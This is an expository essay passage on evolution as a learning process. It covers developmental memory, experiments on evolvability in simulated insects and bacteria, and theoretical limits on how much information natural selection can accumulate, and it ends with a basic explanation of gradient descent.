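Gene 1 mutates as often as before, and its mutations are still as likely to shorten the beak as to lengthen it. But a mutation that used to change half of the beak now changes both halves together, which is the kind of change that helped in the past. This meets the test of informed variation. However, a fully linked beak cannot adapt to a food that requires a long upper half and a short lower one. Its two halves are always equal, so its fitness stays at 0.5, whereas an unlinked beak could reach 0.75.

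In a well-adapted bird, a weak link adds ¼ × *b* × *s*₁ × *s*₂ to fitness. The link therefore raises fitness when the environment favours the same direction for both traits and lowers it when the environment favours opposite directions. If the two kinds of environment are equally common, the effects cancel. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a similar rule for the brain, in which the connection between two nerve cells strengthens when both are active at once. Models of Hebbian learning usually change each connection by a small constant times the product of the two cells' activities.

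Selection does not match Hebbian learning exactly, as Watson and colleagues explain. Hebb's rule strengthens frequent combinations, whether or not they are useful, while selection strengthens those that improve fitness. The two rules differ just after seeds replace flowers. Both halves of the beak are still long, so Hebb's rule would strengthen the link, but a link of 0.1 now lowers fitness from 0.25 to 0.225. The rules match once the genes have adapted to the new food. Selection can therefore approximate Hebbian learning only if each environment lasts long enough for the traits to adapt to it.

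### Developmental memory

Models of larger organisms put the links in a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every gene. The entry *b*ᵢⱼ is the effect of gene *j* on gene *i*, positive if *j* activates *i* and negative if it inhibits it. Development starts from an embryo's levels of gene activity and repeats one calculation:

next level of *i* = (1 − decay) × present level of *i* + production × *f*(sum of *b*ᵢⱼ × level of *j*),

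where *f* is an S-shaped curve that keeps the response within limits. The levels eventually settle, and the settled levels are the adult's traits.

A single matrix can hold several adult forms. The link in the beak, for example, holds two. A link of 1 turns an embryo's contributions of 0.3 and −0.1 into 0.2 for both halves, and contributions of −0.3 and 0.1 into −0.2 for both. Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, studied this effect in networks of genes. After evolving in several environments, a network could recreate the forms that had succeeded in each, even from random starting levels and with no selection at the time.

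Such a memory has limited capacity, because one adult form may require a gene to activate another while a second form requires it to inhibit the same gene. Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypes to remember*, tested networks that had to develop each of several embryos into its own adult form. The number of forms a network could hold grew in proportion to its size, by about two to six for every 100 extra genes. They calculated the matrices for these tests from the desired forms, so the figures show what a network can hold, and selection may achieve less.

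The review *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes a possible case from nature. In the laboratory, researchers induced several species of *Pheidole* ants to produce a caste of very large "supersoldiers", apparently through a developmental programme that the ants' ancestors had last used 45 to 60 million years ago. The ants may have kept the programme because their ordinary castes depend on most of the same genes. Bringing back an ancestor's form is recall, whereas the test of generalisation requires development to produce useful forms that no ancestor had.

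### Simulated insects in new environments

In *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017), Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues tested for this with simulated insects. Each insect had four parts, such as antennae and forewings, that could each be present or absent. The activity of four genes encoded each part. For example, "high, high, low, low" meant a pair of forewings, and "low, low, high, high" meant no forewings. The other 14 patterns gave a malformed part. An insect therefore had 16 traits, each high or low, and 65,536 possible forms (the paper also gives the figure as 4,096). Only 16 of these forms had four well-formed parts. Kouvaris and colleagues grouped each of the 16 with its exact opposite, which left a class of eight.

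Evolution took place in environments that favoured three of the eight insects. Fitness depended on how closely the adult matched the insect that the current environment favoured. The program represented the population by a single genotype, made up of the genes' direct effects and the matrix of links, and replaced it whenever a mutant was fitter. Mutations changed the links by amounts thousands of times smaller than they changed the direct effects, so the links altered slowly over many changes of environment. Kouvaris and colleagues then developed 5,000 random embryos using the evolved links to see which forms development had come to favour. Before evolution, every form had been equally likely.

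The results depended on how often the environment changed during the 24 million generations.

| Generations between changes | What the evolved links produced |
|---|---|
| 2 | One compromise insect that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 | All three targets and, less often, three new members of the class |
| 2 million | The first two targets |
| 4 million | The first target only |

The compromise insect had whichever version of each part was more common among the three targets. At the slowest speeds, the links became so fixed on the first targets that later ones had no effect. At 40,000 generations the network generalised, producing well-formed insects that no environment had favoured. However, it produced the old targets too often, and no speed of change led it to produce the whole class.

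The small number of training insects helps to explain this. Within a part, any two traits always match or always differ, so a strong link between them is right for every insect. Two separate parts, such as antennae and tail, should be independent, because across the class of eight they are both present or both absent in four insects and differ in the other four. But there are only three training insects, an odd number, so in training the two parts must match more often than they differ, or the reverse. Selection therefore favours a weak link between them, which reflects only an accident of the sample. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting: fitting the peculiarities of the training examples and so doing worse on new cases.

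Kouvaris and colleagues changed the environment every 20,000 generations and tracked two errors over time. The training error measured how far the forms produced by development differed from the three training insects, and the second error measured how far they differed from the full class. Both errors fell at first. Later the training error kept falling while the error for the full class began to rise, which means that continued selection was fitting the insects more closely to past environments while making them less suited to those they might face in future.

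They then tried three remedies from machine learning, each of which has a counterpart in nature. The first was noise, in the form of random changes to the target in every generation, which made its finer details harder to fit. At the best level of noise, the error for the full class fell to 0.34, but noise only delayed the overfitting.

The other two remedies penalised links, on the grounds that cells use resources to make regulatory proteins. In one, the penalty was proportional to the square of each link's strength. This kept the error for the full class from rising again, about as well as noise did. In the other, the penalty was proportional to the strength itself, and the error fell to zero. Development produced all eight insects, including one it had not produced under any other condition.

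The two penalties differ in how they treat weak links. If the penalty is proportional to strength, reducing a link from 0.1 to 0 lowers it as much as reducing another from 1 to 0.9. If the penalty is squared, the first reduction lowers it by only 0.01 and the second by 0.19. A proportional penalty therefore removes the weak, accidental links between parts and leaves the strong ones within them. But when the penalty was nearly twice the value that worked best, the network learned nothing. And if antennae and tail had happened to match in all three training insects, the link between them would have looked as reliable as the links within parts, and no penalty could have distinguished it from them.

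In a last experiment, Kouvaris and colleagues froze the evolved links and let only the genes' direct effects evolve, for up to 2,500 generations. They ran the experiment 1,000 times for each of the eight environments. Insects that had evolved in noisy environments or with costly links reached their targets faster than those that had evolved without either, and those with a proportional cost improved most. Without that cost, development could produce only seven of the eight targets.

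In this simulation, selection produced both informed variation and generalisation, but the new insects were all combinations of old parts. If an environment had favoured a different pattern within the forewings, such as "high, low, high, low", the links that helped with the eight familiar insects would have made that pattern harder to produce.

### Bacteria that had to keep switching

In 2022, Wagner wrote that there was little experimental evidence on whether selection improves evolvability, in the biologists' sense. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, report a three-year experiment on this question with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One type makes a lot of cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of a liquid, where there is oxygen. Once a mat exists, mutants that make no cellulose do well by colonising it. These mutants use up the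 oxygen in the liquid, which favours mat-formers again.

Barnett and colleagues set up four groups of eight lineages. Each lineage started from a single mat-forming cell and had six days to produce a mutant that made no cellulose. One such mutant then founded the next culture, which had three days to produce a mat-former, and so on. Because one colony founded each culture, every switch needed a new mutation. A lineage that failed to switch in time went extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place.

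One group died out. In two others, the winning lineages had lost a DNA repair gene, and mutations became 300 to 350 times as common throughout the genome. As in starved microbes, the higher mutation rate did not direct variation towards any particular traits.

In the fourth group, the overall mutation rate stayed the same, but the successful lineages increasingly switched through mutations in one gene, which normally prevents cells from making cellulose. The gene has a seven-letter DNA sequence near its start, GGTGCCC, which the cell sometimes copies twice by mistake. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so seven extra letters change how the rest of the gene is read. This disables the gene, and the cell begins to form a mat. Losing the extra copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more copies, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three.

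Each extra copy also makes further copying mistakes more likely. With one extra copy, such mistakes in the gene were about 450 times as frequent as in the ancestor, and with five, more than 10,000 times. Cells that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells that had become mat-formers through another mutation. As changes to this sequence became common, the share of lineages that went extinct at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

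The experiment shows informed variation in living organisms, because past success changed the proportions in which different mutations arose. The mutations remained unguided, because the sequence gains and loses copies whether or not the cell would benefit from switching at that moment.

It shows recall rather than generalisation, because the bacteria became better at returning to two states their ancestors had already been in. A follow-up experiment kept the same states but changed the timing. Barnett and colleagues founded 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and required a switch every 24 hours. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16. They had adapted to the new pace of change only by evolving further.

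Another finding comes closer to generalisation. When mat-formers switched through the repeated sequence, 21 per cent of the switches came with other mutations, compared with 6 per cent of switches by other routes. Some of these mutations were useful in their own right, and two of them together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40 per cent. But the repeats probably did not cause the extra mutations. Barnett and colleagues suggest instead that lineages that switch early have more time left to adapt in other ways.

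They also suggest how recall might lead to something new. Disease-causing bacteria often have several genes with repeats like these. Ten such genes, each either on or off, would allow 1,024 combinations, including some that no ancestor had. Like the simulated insects, these would be new arrangements of familiar parts. The experiment involved only one such gene and did not test this possibility.

### Present advantage and future use

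Natural selection favours what helps now, so it does not favour a developmental link for being useful in some future environment. Kouvaris and colleagues accept this, and answer that each link in their model spread because it brought the insect closer to its current target or avoided the fitness penalty of another link. The links proved useful later because later environments had the same structure. Similarly, a student can answer a new exam question correctly because of earlier study, without having known the question in advance.

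This answers the objection that the thesis requires foresight, but it does not show that selection generally improves evolvability. In the simulation without noise or costs, selection for present fitness eventually made development less flexible. Generalisation lasted only when simple networks also had an immediate advantage. The simulation does not establish how often real organisms gain enough from having fewer links for generalisation to last, which would have to be measured.

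Biased variation may also bring less benefit than expected. Draghi and Whitlock (2012) built a different model of gene networks, in which organisms could adjust their traits to their surroundings. When the best values of two traits rose and fell together, mutations came to affect both traits together more strongly, as in the beak. But these populations did not generally respond much faster to selection than populations that had evolved in a constant environment.

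Critics can also object that Kouvaris and colleagues built into their simulations the regularity that the network was supposed to discover. They chose environments made from independent parts, which suit a penalty that removes weak links. But they did not specify which traits belonged together. The network initially favoured no form over another and acquired the grouping from three examples. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner needs some bias that fits its problem, and Kouvaris and colleagues say the same of their own results. The process can therefore still be called learning, but it may not work as well outside the simulation, since natural environments may not divide so neatly into independent parts.

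Others suspect that selection among lineages is the real cause of improved evolvability. Over many changes of environment, lineages that vary in useful ways outlast others, and their ways of varying spread with them. Kouvaris and colleagues excluded this process by designing their model to contain only one genotype at a time, so there were no rival lineages. Their result shows that evolvability can improve without selection among lineages when the links bring an immediate benefit.

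In the bacteria, by contrast, selection among lineages was essential. If Barnett and colleagues had not replaced extinct lineages with copies of survivors, all four groups would have died out early. The follow-up experiment shows the role of selection even more clearly. At the first switch, most lineages disabled mat-forming by losing their extra copy, while a few did so by gaining more copies. Both changes met the immediate requirement, but every lineage that had lost its copy failed to switch back the next day and went extinct. The lineages that had gained copies were better able to produce the next mutation, and they prevailed only because the experiment lasted long enough for this to matter.

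Selection among lineages is still natural selection, applied over a longer time, so it doesn't refute the claim that selection learns. But it does require lineages to remain distinct long enough to compete, and the same challenges to recur. Barnett and colleagues call their conditions "contrived", though they point out that bacteria under repeated attack from an immune system face similar ones. Sex makes this harder, because it can separate a gene that produces useful variation from the successful variants it has produced. Lineages can also compete in this way without an experimenter enforcing it. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* describes a long-running experiment with *E. coli* in which the most successful strains were those with the greatest potential for further adaptation.

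The orthodox view allows for much of this. In *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis*, Futuyma (2017) maintains that mutations are not directed towards usefulness and that selection among variants explains adaptation. He adds that the founders of modern evolutionary theory already recognised that development affects which variants can appear. Watson and his colleagues further claim that selection can shape this effect systematically, so that it reflects the structure of past environments. The simulations show that this is possible, and the bacteria are a simple example.

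### Learning without selection

Watson has since argued that this kind of learning does not need natural selection. *Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes a purely physical process. One example is a tangle of weights joined by springs, some of which pull their neighbours together while others push them apart. No arrangement relaxes every spring, so the tangle settles into a compromise, often a poor one. If the springs slowly give way under strain, each adjusts a little to the tangle's resting position. A knock then sends the tangle into a different resting position, and the springs adjust to that one too.

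After many knocks, the springs have adjusted most to the arrangements of neighbouring weights that recur across many resting positions. Strain has therefore made them follow Hebb's rule. Positions that combine many of these arrangements become easier to reach, even if the tangle has never been in them before. In Buckley and colleagues' simulations, such systems settled over time in positions with less and less strain. The springs don't reproduce, and nothing selects among them. According to a workshop paper, *Natural Induction: Conditions for spontaneous adaptation in dynamical systems*, simulated springs, social networks and ecological communities solved Sudoku puzzles and logic problems in this way.

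Buckley and colleagues call the process induction because the resting positions do not fully determine how the springs end up. Several sets of springs would fit the same history, just as several general rules fit the same observed swans, and the tangle ends up with one of them. They contrast it with a bed of clay, which loses the imprint of one object when someone presses in another. Each point on the clay's surface moves independently, so the clay cannot record which features go together. They say selection on traits that vary independently has the same limitation, whereas selection on development can generalise. By this standard, selection is inductive when it changes the links between traits, but not when it only changes the traits one by one.

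Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, apply the idea to organisms. They claim that gene networks, metabolism and ecosystems all meet the basic conditions, and that natural selection may sometimes serve only as a memory for adaptations that natural induction has discovered. This challenges part of the 2016 thesis, which holds that links change because organisms with better links leave more offspring. If links can also improve by giving way under strain, a gene network that reflects past environments is not by itself evidence that selection has learned anything. Selection might only have retained the result. Evolution as a whole would then still learn, but natural selection would not be the part that generalises.

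The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that selection can change how organisms vary. It consists mainly of simulations, and meeting the conditions for a process does not show that the process has occurred. Inheritance is a particular difficulty because an adjustment an organism makes during its life is usually lost when it dies. The strength of a link between two genes also depends largely on their DNA, which strain does not wear down as it does a spring. Biologists could look for the effect in a population where every individual leaves the same number of offspring. If the population's gene networks still became better at dealing with repeated stresses over the generations, selection among those individuals could not be the cause.

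## How much selection can learn when variation is blind

Nearly every account of selection as learning assumes that mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) reports the classic test of this assumption. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, nearly all the cells die, but a few survive and grow into resistant colonies. Either the survivors had mutated before they were exposed to the virus, or contact with the virus made a few cells resistant. Testing the survivors' descendants cannot show which happened, because they would be resistant in both cases.

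Luria and Delbrück realised that counting the survivors in separate cultures could show whether the virus causes resistance or mutations arise before exposure. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of acquiring it at the moment of contact. The counts from similar cultures should then vary only as random samples do, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutations occur while the culture is growing, earlier mutants leave more descendants. In a culture that doubles ten times, a cell that mutates at the first division leaves 512 resistant descendants, and one that mutates at the eighth leaves four. Most cultures should therefore contain few or no resistant cells, and a few cultures should contain very many.

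In one experiment, Luria and Delbrück grew 87 cultures, each from 50 to 500 cells, and spread each culture on a plate covered with virus. Twenty-nine cultures produced no colonies, 17 produced one, and four produced more than 200 each. The mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. If the virus had caused the resistance, less than one culture in a trillion would have had no survivors. To check that their method did not produce the variation, they also took ten samples from a single culture, which had a mean of 51.4 and a variance of only 27.

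The cultures without survivors also gave the mutation rate. If the average culture has *m* mutations, a fraction e^(−*m*) of cultures should have none. Since 29 of the 87 cultures had no survivors, *m* is about 1.1. Each culture held about 240 million cells, so resistance arose about three times in every billion divisions.

Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbrück, revisited*, point out that this test compared only two pure hypotheses. They reanalysed the two largest experiments and added a third hypothesis, in which some mutations arise beforehand and the virus induces others. For one experiment, they ruled out pure induction by a very wide margin, but pure spontaneous mutation was only two to three times as probable as the mixture. None of the three hypotheses fitted the other experiment, because too many of its 87 cultures had very high counts. The 1943 data therefore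 cannot exclude a small induced contribution, though they are not evidence of one.

Some bacteria do acquire heritable resistance from contact with a virus. Using a CRISPR system, a cell inserts a piece of the virus's DNA into its own genome and uses it to recognise the same virus later. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) write in *Historical Highlight* that only about half of bacteria have such systems, and that the strain Luria and Delbrück used lacked a working one. A CRISPR insertion is not blind variation, because the virus determines what the cell adds to its genome. It is still consistent with Donald Campbell's view of foresight if the CRISPR system evolved by selection among blind variants.

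### Mutation in starving bacteria

The virus killed susceptible cells so quickly that they had little time to respond. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported an experiment that gave cells more time. They put *E. coli* with a faulty gene for digesting lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The cells could not grow, but colonies that could digest lactose kept appearing. This seemed hard to explain if all the useful mutations had occurred before the cells were put on the plates. Cairns and colleagues wrote that "bacteria can choose which mutations they should produce" (quoted in Radrizzani and Hurst, 2026, *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*).

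Later experiments did not support this claim. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* (Koonin and Wolf, 2009) reports that more thorough studies, some by Cairns himself, found that lactose does not specifically cause mutations in the lactose gene. *In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often* (2004) notes that many useless mutations also occur.

Biologists still disagree about the mechanism. *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms* (Hastings, Slack and colleagues, 2004) describes two kinds of successful colony. Some have a new mutation that repairs the faulty gene, and others have more than 20 copies of the faulty gene, which still works slightly. One theory is that starvation makes cells mutate more. Another is that cells first gain extra copies of the gene, which let them grow a little and give later mutations more copies to repair. *The σE stress response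 is required for stress-induced mutation and amplification* argues against the second theory, partly because some colonies consisted entirely of repaired cells at the two-cell stage.

*Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* notes that in both theories the mutations occur regardless of their effect on fitness. Starvation may therefore affect when bacteria mutate but not which mutations they produce. A higher mutation rate may help a starving population, but some biologists have suggested that it is only a by-product of repairing damaged DNA.

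### Whether important genes mutate less

Variation could also be less blind if mutations were rarer where they do the most harm. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, reported this pattern in a small flowering plant. They looked for new mutations in lines of plants grown from single seeds, where selection has little chance to remove harmful ones. Mutations were 58 per cent rarer within genes than in the DNA between them, and rarer still in genes the plant cannot live without. Monroe and colleagues suggested that repair proteins are drawn to a chemical mark, H3K4me1, that is common on the packaging of important genes.

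Selection might be too weak to produce this pattern. Suppose harmful mutations occur in a gene once in 100,000 births, and better repair prevents 30 per cent of them. That raises fitness by at most three in a million, which is too little for selection to outweigh chance in a population of 100,000. But if 1,000 genes carry the same mark, repair directed to that mark could raise fitness by three in a thousand. Monroe and colleagues argue along these lines that selection can favour repair across many genes even though it could not do so for one.

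*Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) questioned whether most of the mutations reported by Monroe and colleagues were real. Sequencing machines make far more errors than cells do, especially next to long runs of the same DNA letter. When Wang and colleagues applied standard filters, only 3.7 per cent of 4,322 reported mutations matched their own results. In the more reliable data, essential genes did not mutate significantly less than others. Monroe and colleagues had also used population data as evidence, but *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Charlesworth and Jensen, 2022) showed that selection against harmful mutations could explain that pattern without any difference in mutation rates.

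In *Reply to* Wang and colleagues, Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) objected that the filtered data contained too few mutations to show a difference in essential genes. They acknowledged some errors, and *Author Correction* (Monroe, Srikant and colleagues, 2023) explained that a fault in the code had affected one dataset. But they found the same pattern in more than 10,000 mutations from several experiments that tracked inherited changes. The reduction in mutations within genes disappeared in plants that lacked one of the repair proteins, which is good evidence that repair causes it.

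Radrizzani and Hurst, a past collaborator of Wang's, agree that the earlier reanalysis had too little data. They assembled over 3,500 mutations in *E. coli* and did a similar analysis in yeast. Genes for essential or abundant proteins did not mutate less than others in either species. This is evidence against a general rule that important genes are protected from mutation, but it does not rule out such protection in plants.

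If Monroe and colleagues are right, past selection has influenced where mutations occur, which would modestly satisfy the test of informed variation. The plant would have fewer harmful mutations, but it would be no more likely to produce the particular mutation it needs in a new environment.

### Why simple forms arise more often

Even if every DNA letter mutated equally often, some traits would arise more often than others, because many different genomes can produce the same body. For example, an imaginary worm has eight segments, each smooth or spiny, and a genome of ten bits. The first two bits determine whether development uses one, two, four or all eight of the others. The pattern in those bits repeats until the worm has all eight segments. Unused bits have no effect, so genomes that differ only in those bits produce the same body.

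| Body | Genomes that produce it, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| All segments spiny | 209 |
| Spiny and smooth segments alternating | 81 |
| Two spiny, two smooth, then the same again | 17 |
| One particular body with no repeated pattern | 1 |

A random genome is 209 times as likely to produce an entirely spiny worm as any particular irregular one. A very short instruction can produce the spiny body, whatever bits follow it, while every bit of the genome must be right to produce the irregular body.

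Iain Johnston, Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues (2022) argued in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that real organisms show a similar bias. They studied how proteins assemble into clusters, how RNA molecules fold and how a network of genes controls cell division. In each case, forms with short descriptions came from far more genotypes than complicated ones did. Mutation therefore exposes simple forms to selection more often, and the forms found in nature tend to be simple and symmetrical. They concluded that symmetry may be common even where it brings no advantage.

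This amounts to an inductive bias, because evolution will usually find a simple solution before a complicated one that works equally well. People often prefer the simplest rule that fits their observations, which helps when the world is fairly regular. But the worm's bias towards repeated patterns comes from how its development uses the genome. That bias would be the same if spiny worms had always died young, so it does not by itself show learning from past success. Development that selection has shaped, like the linked beak, can have a bias that reflects past success.

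### A target of 100 bits

How much blind variation can achieve also depends on what selection rewards. Suppose an organism's fitness depends on a string of 100 bits, and one string is best. Finding it by guessing whole strings at random would take 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Suppose instead that each correct bit adds to fitness. A search starts with a string that is half right, flips one bit at random and keeps the new string if it is no worse. When *k* bits are wrong, the chance of flipping one of them is *k* ÷ 100, so the next improvement takes 100 ÷ *k* tries on average. The total is

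100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/2 + 100/1 ≈ 450.

The last bit alone takes 100 tries on average, because most flips at that stage spoil something that was already right.

If only the complete target brings a benefit, this method loses its advantage. All incomplete strings have the same fitness, so the search accepts every flip and wanders until it happens to reach the target, which again takes about 2¹⁰⁰ tries. Parity functions in Valiant's model are hard to evolve for much the same reason.

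Between these extremes, fitness might increase only when all ten bits in a block are correct. The search would then have to find the correct string for each block by chance among 1,024 possibilities, but it could keep each block once it was complete.

| What selection rewards | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Each correct bit | 450 |
| Each correct block of ten | about 34,000 |
| Only the complete string | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

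The mutations are equally blind in all three rows. The difference comes from retention, which can matter only where partial success is rewarded. A biologist who wants to know whether selection could have built an organ therefore has to ask what use its earlier versions were.

### How much information selection can gain in a generation

The search that needed 450 tries found 100 bits, or about 0.22 bits per try. Biologists have tried to estimate a similar rate for whole populations, starting from how many deaths or failures to reproduce selection requires.

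In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane counted the deaths needed for a new gene variant to replace an old one. Suppose organisms with the new variant make up a share *p* of the population, and each of the others has an extra probability *s* of dying. In one generation, selection kills *s*(1 − *p*) of the population and raises the new variant's share by about *sp*(1 − *p*). Each unit of increase therefore costs 1 ÷ *p* in deaths. Adding this up from the starting share *p*₀ to nearly 1 gives

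total deaths ÷ population size = ln(1 ÷ *p*₀).

For a variant that starts in one organism in a million, the total number of deaths is 13.8 times the size of the population. The strength of selection doesn't change this total, because when selection is stronger, more organisms die per generation but the process takes fewer generations. Haldane took 30 times the population size as typical for species with two copies of each gene. If such a species could survive losing a tenth of its members this way each generation, it could replace one gene about every 300 generations.

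The geneticist Motoo Kimura converted this cost into information in 1961. A variant that spreads from a share *p*₀ of the population to all of it represents log₂(1 ÷ *p*₀) bits, or about 20 bits if it started at one in a million. Dividing those bits by Haldane's cost gives about 1.44 bits for each population's worth of deaths. Using a cost of about 0.2 of a population's worth per generation, Kimura estimated that selection accumulates 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian period began.

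Robert Worden derived a similar limit in *A speed limit for evolution* (1995), but for the information expressed in an organism's traits. He calculated that a whole species can gain at most a few bits per generation, and any one part of the body only a small fraction of a bit. He inferred that the human brain differs from the chimpanzee's by at most five kilobytes of genetic design information.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky used a limit of about one bit per generation to estimate how much useful information a genome can hold. Mutation damages DNA in every generation, and selection has to remove the damage as fast as it appears. If each DNA letter mutates once in 10⁸ generations and selection can correct only about one letter per generation, it can maintain about 10⁸ letters, or 25 megabytes at two bits per letter. A later summary of the essay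 on LessWrong, which hosts it, withdrew the argument because computer simulations had failed to support it, but still describes some limit of this kind as likely.

#### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay had already described a model in which the limit of one bit fails, in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). Each organism has a genome of *G* bits, and its fitness is the number of correct ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. Without sex, the population gains about one correct bit per generation, because the survivors soon become close relatives who differ only by recent mutations. Sex keeps mixing the genomes, so the organisms continue to differ by much more. If a fraction *f* of the bits is correct, the gain is about

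0.62 × √(*G* × *f* × (1 − *f*)) bits per generation.

With 10,000 bits, half of them correct at the start, the first generation gains 31 correct bits. The population could reach the target in about 250 generations, compared with thousands for a population without sex. MacKay assumes the population is large enough not to lose correct bits by chance, and that each bit contributes separately to fitness.

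Some of the disagreement between these limits is about what counts as a bit, because MacKay's are correct positions in the genome. One can measure information by how far the genomes have moved from random strings:

information = *G* × [1 + *f* log₂ *f* + (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*)].

By this measure, the 31 positions gained in the first generation amount to only 0.3 bits, because a genome that is 50.3 per cent correct is still almost random. But when 90 per cent of the positions are correct, the population gains about 19 more in a generation, which amount to about 59 bits. So even by the stricter measure, a sexual population can gain far more than one bit per generation.

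It can do this because selection acts on many positions at once. The death of an organism with several wrong bits removes its copies of all of them from the population, whereas Haldane's calculation assumes a separate set of deaths for each gene. Small changes also take little selection, because the amount needed to shift the share of one bit grows with the square of the shift. Shifting 10,000 bits slightly therefore takes much less selection than shifting a few a long way.

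Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik (2022) proved a limit that allows for sex in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare the states a population is likely to reach under selection with those it would reach by chance alone, and define information as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Their limit is

information gained per generation ≤ population size × cost of selection,

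where the cost depends on how much fitness varies. In the dish of three strains, for example, one generation of selection shifts the shares by 0.23 bits. If the population were held at 1,000 cells, each cell of the next generation would be a separate draw from the new shares, and the limit would be about 230 bits.

This limit is higher than Kimura's because it covers the state of the whole population, including the exact share of every variant. It holds for any pattern of selection, mutation and recombination, and Hledík and colleagues show that a single genome cannot contain more information than the population does. They also find that information takes less selection to maintain when it is spread across many genes, with the favoured variant of each only slightly more common than expected by chance, than when one gene is completely fixed. So selection is limited, but not to a universal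 figure such as one bit per generation.

### A population compared with a Bayesian learner

These limits do not show how much of the available evidence a population uses. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compares a simulated population with a Bayesian learner at identifying the fitter of two types. The population started with 500 organisms of each type, and type A was twice as fit as type B. At each step, one organism reproduced, with fitter organisms more likely to be chosen, and its offspring replaced a randomly chosen organism. There was no mutation, and chance could shift the population towards either type.

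The learner was told that one type was twice as fit as the other, but not which. At each step, it used Bayes' rule to update its probabilities according to whether the number of A's rose, fell or stayed the same. It also chose the mix of types for each step, picking the one from which it expected to learn most. Miller-Dickson and colleagues treated the share of A's as the population's confidence that A was fitter. Over 12,000 runs, the learner became nearly certain after about 100 steps, while the population took about 10,000 steps, or ten generations.

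When the types are equally common, the number of A's rises with a probability of 1/3 if A is fitter and 1/6 if B is, and these probabilities are swapped for a fall. Each rise therefore doubles the odds that A is fitter, and each fall halves them. If rises outnumber falls by ten, the odds are about 1,000 to 1, so the learner is 99.9 per cent sure that A is fitter. The population has only gone from 500 A's to 510, so its "confidence" in A, measured by the share of A's, is 51 per cent.

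But the share of a type is a poor measure of what a population has learned. Miller-Dickson and colleagues also counted how often each method would pick the wrong type if it had to choose at a given step, taking the majority type as the population's choice. By this measure, the population did about as well as a Bayesian learner that watched the same sequence of births and deaths without controlling the mix. The learner that chose its own mixes did better than both. The population's composition therefore indicated the right answer early on, but the shares were slow to reflect how strong the evidence was.

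The comparison also favours the learner in some ways. It was given the two possible answers in advance and could reset the mix at every step, which no natural population can do. Its confidence also fluctuated much more. A population that switched entirely to one type after 100 births would sometimes eliminate the better type, and could never recover it without mutation. Miller-Dickson and colleagues suggest that slow change may protect a population from such mistakes, but they simulated only a constant environment, so they did not test this.

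### Reasons for failure and fitness valleys

The 100-bit target shows how much slower a search is without information about why a trial failed. With 50 bits wrong, someone who could see which ones would correct them all at once. Someone who saw only each string's score, but kept a record, could flip each position once and keep the improvements, which takes 100 tries. Blind search takes 450 because it repeats flips that have already failed.

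Blind variation also makes it hard to cross a fitness valley, where a useful change requires two or more mutations that are harmful on their own. An engineer who understands how two parts work together can change both in one attempt. In a population, a lineage with one harmful mutation has to acquire the other by chance before it dies out.

Suppose that two mutations each occur once in a million divisions, that either one alone reduces fitness by ten per cent, and that the two together are beneficial. New mutants keep appearing while selection removes old ones, so about ten cells in a million carry each single mutation at any time. In a population of a billion bacteria, a cell with both mutations appears about once every 50 generations. In a population of 10,000, such a cell appears about once every five million generations. If three mutations are necessary, and cells with only one or two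 of them are ten per cent less fit, a cell with all three appears about once every 1.7 million generations, even among a billion bacteria. Some cells with the beneficial combination will also die by chance before they can spread.

A population can cross a fitness valley even when variation is blind, but crossing becomes much harder as the number of harmful steps increases. A change in the environment can also remove the valley. If crossing requires two mutations and a drug makes one of them useful for a time, that mutation can spread, and the other then needs to occur in only one of the many carriers.

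## Whether training a neural network resembles selection

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes millions of parts in one attempt, but it relies on much less understanding than the engineer who changes two. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a picture, into an output, such as a label. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and training searches for values that make the output right. Each step of gradient descent has three parts.

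1. The network processes some training examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are.
2. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the errors and calculates, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly.
3. Every parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to its slope.

Suppose a network has two parameters, and the slope of the loss is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. If the step size is 0.01, the first parameter falls by 0.03 and the second by 0.04, and the loss falls by about 0.03 × 3 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.25. A population would need several mutations to reveal that both parameters should fall. Backpropagation finds every slope with only a few times as much computing as measuring the loss once, even if the network has a billion parameters.

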